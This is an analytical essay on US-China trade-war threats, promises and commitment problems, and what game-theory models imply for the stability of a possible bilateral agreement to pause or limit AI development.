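American politics may explain the timing better than an effort to pressure Xi. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. She used to head a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Trump said that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

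The department's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent, who negotiates with China, runs the Treasury, so he also had a hand in the restriction, and its timing is hard to blame on a department that was out of touch with the talks. But Washington did not publicly offer to withdraw the rule in return for anything, and without a demand the rule was not a threat, whatever its effect.

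China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way". Two days later, Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen.

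The Shenzhen meeting brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). The governments had set up a Board of Trade after the May summit to manage disputes. It had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and Ng reported that its agricultural working group would meet soon. AsiaOne expected the leaders to leave the next extension of the truce until the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the truce expires. Meanwhile, a US senator introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status.

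### Bluffs, successes and lessons

In May 2025, the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong coined the phrase "Trump always chickens out", and many investors came to treat the president's tariff threats as bluffs. The threats could also have been real and worked, or each government may have discovered how much the other could hurt it and settled with neither side winning.

| Threat or measure | Did its maker carry it out? | What the other side did | What followed |
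|---|---|---|---|
| US: 50 more points of tariff unless China withdrew its own (7 April 2025) | Yes, two days later | China added 50 points too | Rates peaked at 145% and 125%, then both fell in May |
| China: licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Yes, without an ultimatum | The US restricted software and engine parts | Both sides eased restrictions after London, but the licences remained |
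| US: affiliates rule (September 2025) | Yes, for six weeks | China announced wider rare-earth controls | The US suspended the rule for a year |
| China: wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | Only in part | Trump threatened a 100% tariff | China suspended the controls for a year |
| US: extra 100% tariff (October 2025) | No | China suspended its wider controls in return for American concessions | Trump dropped the tariff |
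| China: more countermeasures if the US added restrictions (August 2026) | Not yet in response to the remote-access rule, as of reports on 21 November | The US issued the remote-access rule | China repeated its warning |

A "no" in the second column can mean either that the threat was a bluff or that it worked, since the sender has nothing to punish once the other side gives way. In the bluffing model with the higher audience cost, senders carry out only 20 of every 100 threats. Counting the other 80 as bluffs would misclassify 20 real threats that worked. This is called the selection problem, because the outcome of a threat affects what outsiders can observe about it.

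The threats that governments carried out are also a biased sample. A government usually has to carry out a threat only when the other side has refused to give way, so these cases make threats look less effective than they are. Some of the most effective threats may be missing from the table because officials made them in private and no restriction followed.

The ultimatum of 7 April avoids much of this problem. Trump named a demand, a penalty and a deadline. China let the deadline pass and he imposed the penalty on time, so the threat was not a bluff. China had also made clear that it would retaliate, and it did so at every step until the tariffs were too high for another increase to matter.

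However, a government may be willing to impose a tariff but unable to keep it for long. The 145% rate lasted about five weeks. Bessent told investors in April, while it was in force, that neither side could sustain such tariffs, and Trump said much the same about the 100% tariff in October. If the United States was implicitly threatening to hold out until China gave in, that threat may well have been a bluff. China has kept its rare-earth licences for 20 months, which suggests it can hold out longer. But licences are also easier to keep than tariffs. A tariff of 145% disrupts nearly all of a country's imports from its rival, while a licence system lets officials choose which customers to supply and how quickly.

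American retreats are also easier to see. Trump and Bessent talked openly about what they could not sustain, and Washington published its list of exemptions, while Beijing said little about its own. A count of public retreats will therefore include more American ones even if both governments had equal trouble with the costs.

Whether the threats worked depends on what they were for. In April 2025, Trump demanded that China withdraw its retaliation, but China kept it in place until the United States cut its own tariffs. In Geneva, each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, which looks much more like an exchange than a surrender. In London, China traded rare-earth licences for American software and engine parts. The July decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China is the best candidate for a threat that worked, because American officials themselves connected it to rare earths.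 But those officials had an interest in presenting a decision that Nvidia wanted as a clever trade.

People cite the October episode most often, and it fits all three explanations. Trump may have been bluffing, since he called his own tariff unsustainable and never imposed it. His threat may also have worked, since China suspended its new controls before most of them took effect. China's controls might equally have been a bluff, or a successful threat to get the United States to suspend the affiliates rule, which it did in the same deal. Or both leaders may have remembered the spring and decided not to repeat it. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what Trump would have done on 1 November if Xi had refused to give way, and what Xi would have done on 1 December.

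The idea that the two governments learned from each other fits the whole period best. In bargaining terms, the fight revealed private information. Before April 2025, both knew that American factories depended on Chinese rare earths, but Washington could not be sure that Beijing would cut supplies, and Beijing could not be sure that Trump would accept a near-embargo. If the fight taught them this, later fights should have been shorter and less damaging, and they were. The April escalation halted much of US-China trade for weeks. The October one ended after three weeks, before most of the threatened measures took effect. In August 2026, China chose targets it could easily release.

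There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, the United States issued the affiliates rule in September 2025, after China had shown that spring what it could do with rare earths. Either the responsible officials had not learned from this, or they did not expect such a strong reaction to a rule about subsidiaries. Second, relations may have been calmer in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with learning, since the two presidents had three summits to protect that year and Trump wanted good news before the midterm elections.

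China's warning about the remote-access rule may turn out to be a cleaner test. In August, the commerce ministry threatened to act if the United States introduced new restrictions. The United States then took one of the two steps that the Eurasia Group had thought would endanger the truce. By 21 November, AsiaOne was reporting China's vow to retaliate but no retaliation against the rule, which is what we would expect to see at this stage if the threat were a bluff.

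China's inaction so far could also be patience. The ministry set no deadline, and its phrase about the United States "going its own way" lets it decide later that Washington has changed course. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies can continue without a licence until mid-February, a month after the truce expires, so much of the harm to China has not yet happened. Beijing can wait until Miami, where it might agree not to retaliate in exchange for a softer version of the rule. If the 90 days run out, the rule stays as it is and China still does nothing, the warning will look much more like a bluff.

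### Concessions with an expiry date

A threat is believable if the other side expects its maker to do harm, while a promise requires the other side to expect restraint, even after it has given up what it was trading. The trade war provided plenty of evidence that both governments will do harm even when it also hurts them, but much less evidence that they will show restraint. Threats need restraint too, because China gains nothing by giving in to a tariff threat if it expects the tariff anyway. This is why Beijing complained so loudly about the restrictions that followed the talks in Geneva and Madrid, and why Washington complained about the slow licences.

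Most of the concessions were fixed-term suspensions. The Geneva pause ran for 90 days and then another 90, the Busan truce for a year, and the latest extension for two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. "Absent a future extension", the rule was then due to apply again indefinitely. Bessent's September announcement implied that Washington would renew this suspension along with the rest of the truce. Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) lists in detail the measures that China suspended again on 9 November, but does not mention whether the United States renewed its own suspensions.

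China has suspended several of its trade measures until 10 January, and its officials can bring them all back by letting that date pass. The suspension covers 24 percentage points of the 34% tariff from April 2025 (China still collects the other 10), export controls on certain critical minerals, restrictions on 11 American companies on one blacklist and 16 on another, and port fees. Chinese officials also reserved the right to adjust their tariffs sooner if the United States replaces the duties that the Supreme Court struck down, which it has said it intends to do.

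The Busan concessions were temporary, and they also required little sacrifice from either side. China suspended controls it had announced three weeks before, and the United States suspended a rule that was a month old. On these two issues, both governments ended up roughly where they had been in the summer. If Alexander is right that governments create restrictions in order to trade them away, then a long list of concessions may be very weak evidence of what either would sacrifice for an agreement.

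The rule on H200 sales is different because it has no expiry date. But the Commerce Department still decides on every licence and can change the rule quickly. It issued the 132-page remote-access rule, for example, without asking for comments first. In the same document, it repealed most of a worldwide system of chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration, including controls on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce the rules it repealed.

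Short terms have the advantage that each government finds out every few months whether the other will renew, and loses little if it refuses. So far both have preferred another extension to another escalation like April's. But they have also learned to give as little as possible at a time. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters in November that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" and would go step by step, according to AsiaOne. If Washington reasons the same way, each side will hold something back because it expects the other to.

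A two-month suspension suits tariffs better than it would suit a compute limit. A government can stop collecting tariffs and start again with little preparation. Under a two-month compute limit, a developer could assemble chips and data for its next big training run, then start the run the day the limit expired without breaking any promise.

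## The commitment problem: why a sincere promise may not last

A promise with no expiry date can fail too. Suppose one of the two bakers has ordered an oven big enough to supply the whole street, and it will arrive in spring. Until then, both bakers gain from closing on Sundays, because each can punish the other for opening. Once the oven is running, its owner could open every Sunday, undercut the rival and put them out of business. The owner may sincerely promise not to. The rival may believe the promise is sincere and still expect the owner to break it in spring, when the rival can no longer hit back. So the rival might start a price war now, while there is still a chance of winning.

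In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer today fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. A bluff depends on one side hiding information from the other, but a commitment problem can arise even when both sides tell the truth and know everything about each other.

In the trade war, each government learned how much the other could hurt it, and their later fights were shorter. Such learning does not solve a commitment problem, and can even lead to a fight sooner. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. While British and French leaders were unsure what would satisfy Hitler, they made larger and larger concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British became more certain that nothing they could accept would satisfy him, and they went to war.

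### When power is about to shift

Fearon set out the problem in the same 1995 paper that explained why governments disbelieve each other's warnings. Suppose everyone agrees that one country is weaker today but will be stronger next year. It will then be able to demand more, and no court can hold it to a promise not to. The other country must weigh fighting now against the peace it would have to accept next year, and it may choose to fight even if it never expects its rival to attack.

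In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it push harder against Austria in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon argued that such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. In his view, this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

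Powell worked out how fast the shift must be. Two sides divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each values next year's prize at d today, where the discount factor d is less than 1, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − d). In year t, either side can act alone, for instance by going to war. Side 1 can expect to get M₁(t) by doing so, and side 2 can expect M₂(t). Acting alone destroys part of the prize, so M₁(t) and M₂(t) add up to less than B.

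Side 1 is getting stronger. To keep the peace, it must offer side 2 at least M₂(t). It can give up all of this year's prize, but from next year it will insist on at least M₁(t+1), because it could take that much by force. No peaceful deal is possible if

d·M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

A deal fails if side 1's power grows by more in a year (the left-hand side) than the two sides would save by not fighting (the right-hand side).

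Suppose d is 0.9, so B is 10, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Side 1 has a 30% chance of winning today, which makes M₁ 2.4 and M₂ 5.6, so peace saves 2. If side 1's chance will rise to 50% next year and stay there, the left-hand side is 1.2, which is less than 2, and a deal is possible. If it will rise to 70%, the left-hand side is 2.64, and side 2 does better to fight at once. If the rise to 70% is spread equally over two years, neither year's rise breaks the condition by itself, but side 2 can foresee the second and still does slightly better to fight at once. If it is spread over four equal yearly steps, a deal is possible again.

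Either the United States or China could be the rising side. If American developers are about to build far more capable AI, China has to consider what the United States will do with it. An agreement could also slow American developers while Chinese companies catch up in chips, and the United States would have to consider what China will want once the gap has closed.

Power also shifts when governments bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. Advanced chips are a bit like those islands. If Washington sold China chips in exchange for a promise, Chinese developers would keep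 the computing power even if Beijing broke the promise.

### How late is too late

Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken promise. The standard model of this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side either complies or cheats every quarter. A side always does better that quarter by cheating, but both sides do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Each receives R if both comply and P if both cheat, and a side that cheats alone receives T. Each side complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, which takes k quarters, and cheats from then on.

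A side that always complies receives R every quarter, worth R/(1 − d) in total, where d is now the discount factor for a quarter. A cheat receives T for k quarters and P ever after, worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ]/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, compliance is worth 30. With T = 5, cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six quarters and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven. The agreement therefore holds if detection takes six quarters, but not if it takes seven.

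| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest delay at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 quarters |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 quarters |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 quarters |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 quarter |
| 30 | 0.93 | None |

More patient governments can tolerate slower discovery. If d were 0.95, for example, the limit for T = 10 would be four quarters instead of two. But a government that doubts the agreement will last, for instance after a change of leader, may discount the future more, and a lower d makes the agreement less likely to last.

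All of this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat after discovery. If cheating wins a lead so large that the victim no longer can, the cheat keeps receiving T forever. Since T is larger than R, cheating is then the better choice however patient both sides are. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because the victim would be dead. Early discovery helps only if it comes while the victim can still punish the cheat.

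### How much time a lead would leave

Bessent's remark in November that China was "probably many years behind" was about chips. The gap in finished models may be much shorter, because Chinese developers can copy American methods and have been able to rent American chips abroad. The formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is built around a six-month lead, within the range of four to eight months that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used in a worked example. Both figures are judgements, not measurements. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage wrote that the balance between private developers was already shifting within weeks and months. If T is 10 in the table above, the longest tolerable delay is six months, equal to the whole lead in Gan's model.

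In that model, two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI for three years. They keep building data centres, and their compute doubles every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months because it has more compute, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader would have to respond.

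As that time shrinks, the countries have to spend more on inspections to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if their price is halved. If the country that is behind has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up. In that case, no agreement can start at the original price.

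At first, inspectors would need only a 32% chance of discovering cheating in time to make a cheat no better off than a country that complies. This follows from the values Gan assigns to compliance (2.5), successful cheating (3.2) and an open race (1). Gan chose these values as illustrations, so the exact months matter less than whether they rise or fall. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the main example, the original leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after the pause, even if its rival had cheated from the start and been ahead for at least two years.

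### Whether AI makes the problem unsolvable

Some people conclude that no agreement to slow AI development could hold. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view, quotes a blunt version of it: "They win and you lose." The argument needs four premises:

1. A country that gets far enough ahead in AI will have an advantage that its rival cannot answer.
2. By cheating, a country could get that far ahead before its rival discovered the cheating and responded.
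3. Each country would rather win alone than keep the agreement.
4. No smaller or more gradual agreement would avoid the problem.

If all four are true, neither government should believe the other's promise to hold back, even if it is sincere.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will give anyone an unanswerable military advantage. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human mental work, is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy or block nearly every enemy weapon on the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested in real conditions. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. So a nuclear-armed China or United States that lost the AI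 race would still be very dangerous to invade.

This is a good reason to doubt the first premise in its strongest form, but even without conquest, a government could gain a great deal, such as economic dominance or more bargaining power over Taiwan. In the repeated game, T might be very high even though the other side could still punish. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a lead it can't counter may still attack to prevent it.

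How long cheating could stay hidden depends mostly on what inspectors can see of data centres and chips. Gan's results suggest that the second premise is more likely to hold late in a long pause than early on. They also suggest that it is more likely to hold when the two countries have nearly equal compute than when one is well ahead.

The third premise depends on how governments weigh winning against the danger of losing control of the technology. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On that assumption, a country that pauses alone always loses security, and both end up cutting safety to a minimum. But this measure leaves out the danger the two countries share, so it cannot show how they would behave if they took that danger seriously.

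*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which cutting back on safety harms both countries. Exactly one of two identical countries builds AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either speeds up development by cutting back on safety, both lose c. A country that stays careful while its rival speeds up has a chance x of coming first, where x is below 0.5. The model is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Speeding up alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 2. Both countries race if c is below 2, but if c is above 2, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

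Even then, both countries might race, because in this model the full danger arises as soon as one speeds up, and the second adds nothing to it by joining. The two governments would need a way to assure each other that neither will start racing. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the countries agree about the size of the danger, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

The danger may have to be quite large before countries prefer to pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% risk that the winner of a race loses control of a superintelligent system, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. In the harshest version of their model, the loser of the race gets nothing and even a small lead is a large advantage. If two countries are exactly tied, the formulas imply that both will race unless losing control would be at least 1.6 times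 as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above that ratio, each prefers to pause if the other does, but a country would pause while its rival raced only if the ratio were above 8.9.

When one country has a clear lead, the country behind has more reason to race than the leader does. If one country has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, it will always pause if its rival does. But its rival will race unless losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the United States has a large lead, China may therefore need more reassurance than the United States does.

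That reassurance could include making defeat less frightening. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe victory, the threshold for two equal countries would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concluded that the United States would find it hard to credibly promise not to abuse a decisive AI advantage if adversaries were very sure both that it would win one and that it wanted to use it against them. Such a promise would be more feasible if they were uncertain.

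Shared danger makes cooperation easier in other models too. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop AI unsafely earn 68 each before the danger is counted, while two who are always careful earn 59 each. The careful pair does better once unsafe development carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything, although unsafe play remains tempting in every round. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the more both sides would lose in a race, the less sure each has to be that the other is complying, so inspections can be far from perfect.

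But a very dangerous race is also a poor punishment for cheating. Gan's main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation of such a race puts the chance at 80%. At 80%, a leader that catches its rival cheating early in the pause would do better to keep waiting than to resume racing. The rival can predict this, so no amount of inspection deters it. The threat to resume racing becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and by month 10.4 inspections cost too much.

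The models can't show how seriously Trump and Xi take the danger. Trump opposes guardrails that might end the United States' lead, which suggests he thinks falling behind is worse than the risk from AI. Xi's calls for coordination don't show whether he is worried, since China would gain from slowing the United States either way.

Taking smaller steps is the most practical answer to the commitment problem. Fearon noted that when countries bargain over territory, the problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would cause a jump in power. Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, recommends small steps towards broader US-China cooperation on AI because continued talks can lead to agreements even without immediate trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a useful way to compare possible agreements, by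 how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. A compute limit that lasted a few months at a time, with inspections before each renewal, might keep that gain small.

Small steps in compute could produce large jumps in capability, and some steps cannot be reversed. Developers can restart a training run, but they cannot unlearn a method that a rival has shown them. Governments could begin with promises that offer little reward for cheating, such as a promise to report AI accidents. A government that hides an accident may avoid embarrassment, but it does not gain a permanent lead over its rival.

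## Who can bind each government

A promise can also fail when the government that made it still wants to keep it. Suppose one of the two bakers co-owns the shop with a sister who never agreed to close on Sundays. If she opens it on a Sunday, the rival loses as many customers as if the baker had lied.

Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with a foreign government at one table and with those at home who can block or undo the deal at another. These may be legislators, officials, companies or generals. Putnam called their approval ratification, whether or not anyone votes. In 1930, for instance, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

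A leader's win-set is the set of deals that would win approval at home, and two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and China are bargaining over how many advanced chips a year the United States will sell in return for a Chinese promise on AI. China would accept any number above 200,000, and the American president any number below 600,000. If Congress would block sales of more than 400,000, the range of possible deals narrows in the president's favour, because he can truthfully say he cannot offer more. American negotiators used this tactic on Panama in the 1970s, warning that a canal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. But if Congress would block anything above 100,000, no deal is possible.

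Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its word, as in the commitment problem, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the approval it needs. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Clinton's reversal over the Taiwanese president's visa in 1995 was probably another involuntary defection. But a government that wants to break a promise can also blame its legislature.

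Negotiators can worry more about involuntary defection, where a government is unable to keep its promise, than about deliberate cheating. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise in exchange for German and Japanese measures to stimulate their economies. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could have taken their concessions without giving anything back. He kept his word, and Putnam found that the negotiators had worried mainly about whether he could deliver. The three countries were allies, though, and Chinese and American officials trust each other much less.

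### What a successor can drop

An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which can attach conditions that the president must accept before ratifying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, commentators estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements are instead executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate as treaties. Congress authorises some by ordinary law, as it did the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. A leaders' statement is a political promise with no legal force.

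| Form | Who must approve it | What a later president must do to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Give notice as the treaty requires; lawyers disagree about whether Congress must consent |
| Executive agreement authorised by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Give notice, but laws that carry out the agreement stay in force until Congress repeals them |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Give whatever notice the agreement requires |
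| Leaders' statement | The leaders | Change the policy |

The Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Withdrawal from International Agreements, & More from CRS*. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan 2018) describes a long-standing debate between Congress and the executive branch over the procedure. In practice, presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. A treaty is therefore believable more because 67 senators, usually from both parties, have supported it than because it is hard to leave. A later president who wanted to drop it would probably have to argue with some of them.

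Presidents may have to make concessions to win Senate votes for a treaty. Barack Obama won approval for the New START nuclear treaty in 2010 after pledging about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons work. People often say that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, because voters would have suspected a dove of weakness. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control, accepts this logic but argues that dovish presidents can get around the problem, for example by making deals with other politicians. On AI, senators might demand stricter chip controls in return for their votes, and Beijing might then lose interest in the treaty.

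The Lima statement, the September texts and the Shenzhen understanding belong in the last row of the table. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could abandon all three on the first day in office without telling anyone.

### Courts, Congress and a divided cabinet

A president may also lose the power to do what he has threatened or promised. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump had based both his fentanyl tariffs and those of April 2025 on this 1977 law. It lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them.

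Trump used a different law to impose the 10% duty on all imports, which could last only 150 days unless Congress extended it. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, thought an extension was unlikely so close to the midterm elections. The duty expired on 24 July, and the forced-labour tariffs replaced it. They rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices. According to Trivium China's *US imposes new forced labor tariffs on China and other trade partners* (2026), they are widely seen as a way to restore the tariffs the court had struck down.

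The new tariffs took much longer to impose than those of April 2025, when Trump more than tripled his main tariff on China in about a week. The Office of the US Trade Representative opened its investigations on 12 March 2026, held two rounds of hearings and received more than 2,100 public comments before acting on 23 July (USTR 2026).

Even so, companies are contesting both replacements. The Court of International Trade ruled against the 10% duty, and two businesses have asked an appeals court to uphold that decision (Law360, *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*). The trade court heard arguments against the forced-labour tariffs at the end of September (Law360, *Trump's Rationale On Forced Labor Tariffs Misses, CIT Told*). But the Section 301 tariffs of Trump's first term were hard to strike down (China Daily, *Trump administration to impose new tariffs of 10 to 12.5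 percent*, 2026).

The ruling makes sudden American tariff threats less believable. It should also make a promise not to raise tariffs slightly more believable, since a president who wants to break it will often have to hold hearings first. But it complicated the Busan bargain, in which Trump had halved the fentanyl tariff. The court then abolished the other half without China giving anything in return, and five months later China faced a new tariff on unrelated grounds. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Trump had bargained with a tariff he had no legal power to impose, and that losing in court would not stop him from finding a substitute.

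The ruling did not affect export controls, which rest on other laws. Congress may narrow what a president can offer on those controls. The House has passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend them to chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. The Associated Press reported in November that senators were also considering bills to let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, to have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on chipmaking exports. If Congress wrote the remote-access rule into law, Trump could not suspend it in a deal with Xi, as he did with the affiliates rule. China would have more reason to believe the restriction would last and less reason to offer anything for its removal.

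Trump's cabinet disagreed openly about Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 13 November, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted to blacklist the company for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, called his remarks an unusually public rebuke.

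Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting, but the Commerce Department denied this. They also found that the department had added no companies to its main blacklist in more than a year.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that Trump said one of the two men "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wanted "a blowup". It also cites a *Washington Post* report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions, and that Lutnick had resisted for fear of a trade war. The remote-access rule followed on 16 November. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a specialist who said they had never before seen the department's export-control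 office issue a rule that other agencies had written.

A foreign government would struggle to work out American policy from this. Bessent was pushing for tighter controls, while Lutnick's delay helped protect the truce Bessent had negotiated. Bessent also said on 13 November that Trump wanted China to receive no Nvidia chip above the H100, then said a week later that China could buy the H200. The inconsistency may have been a slip, since the two chips calculate at about the same speed and differ mainly in memory. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the new rule departed from what the two countries had agreed.

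Nvidia also had influence. Jensen Huang was close to both Trump and Lutnick, and Trump gave him a National Medal of Science in October. Curi and Caputo cite a *New York Times* report that a Commerce official stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that a person familiar with the investigation denied any such intervention, and that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips. With that much at stake, Nvidia is a player at the domestic table in Putnam's two-level game. Its lobbying makes American promises to sell chips easier to keep and promises to withhold them harder.

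Putnam concluded that a divided government may have more possible deals than a united one. Suppose 45 legislators out of 100 would accept only deal A, another 45 would accept only deal B, and 10 would accept either. Either deal would pass with 55 votes. If 90 accepted only A and 10 accepted either, B would fail. But his conclusion applies when the factions want different things from an agreement. Bessent and Lutnick seem to have disagreed mainly about how far to push China, and Putnam expected that kind of split to increase the risk of involuntary defection.

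### Who gives orders in China

Xi leads the Communist Party, chairs the Central Military Commission and is head of state. No independent court can overturn his decisions, and no opposition party can campaign against them. The standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties, but it follows the party leadership. Even so, China does not ratify every treaty it signs. It signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has never ratified it. Xi also has no fixed date for leaving office, because China abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018 and the party's top post never had a formal limit.

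Below Xi, different organisations control what an AI agreement would need. The commerce ministry issues export licences, including those for rare earths, and announces retaliation. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services for the public. The armed forces answer to the party through the military commission, not to the government ministries. He Lifeng can therefore negotiate over tariffs and rare earths but cannot commit the military. Bessent has no authority over the Pentagon either, so neither of the two men who opened the AI dialogue can make a promise about weapons without his president.

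Central control does not guarantee coordination. In January 2011, the Chinese air force made the first public test flight of its J-20 stealth fighter while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. Gates said afterwards that President Hu Jintao and the other civilians at their meeting had seemed unaware of the flight. Xi Jinping has since tightened his hold on the armed forces, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The expulsion is evidence that Xi can remove commanders, but also that he did not trust one of the most senior.

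Companies and provinces can also break a promise that Beijing means to keep. China agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions from eastern China had risen after 2012, mostly around Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had picked up the gas. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. So the state could enforce its promise, but foreign scientists had to make the problem public first.

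### Whether democracies keep promises better

Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make a country's promises more believable. A parliament that takes part early reveals what it will accept, and the government cannot easily reverse a policy alone once parliament has approved it. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliances when war came. In 2009, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance after a leader with different supporters took power, but democracies were not.

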